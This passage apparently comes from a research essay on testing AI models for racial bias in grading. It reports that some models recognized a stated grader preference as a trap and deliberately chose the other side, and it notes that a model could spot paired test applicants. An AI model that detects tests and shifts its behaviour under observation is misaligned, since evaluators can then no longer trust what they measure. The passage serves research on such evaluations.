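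The biggest difficulty is that a model might recognize the experiment. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt stated the grader's preference, some models treated it as a trap and deliberately chose the other side. The researchers used documents partly to avoid this, but a capable model could still notice that thousands of applicants come in pairs that differ only in race. Mixing the pairs into ordinary work would make the test harder to recognize.

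Comparing the explanations would also test Anthropic's argument about rules. If the copy taught the legal rule became much less fair when the grader ignored race gaps, while the copy taught ethical reasons did not, that would be direct evidence that legal training can teach self-protection. If both copies stayed equally fair, developers would have less reason to worry about teaching fairness through law.
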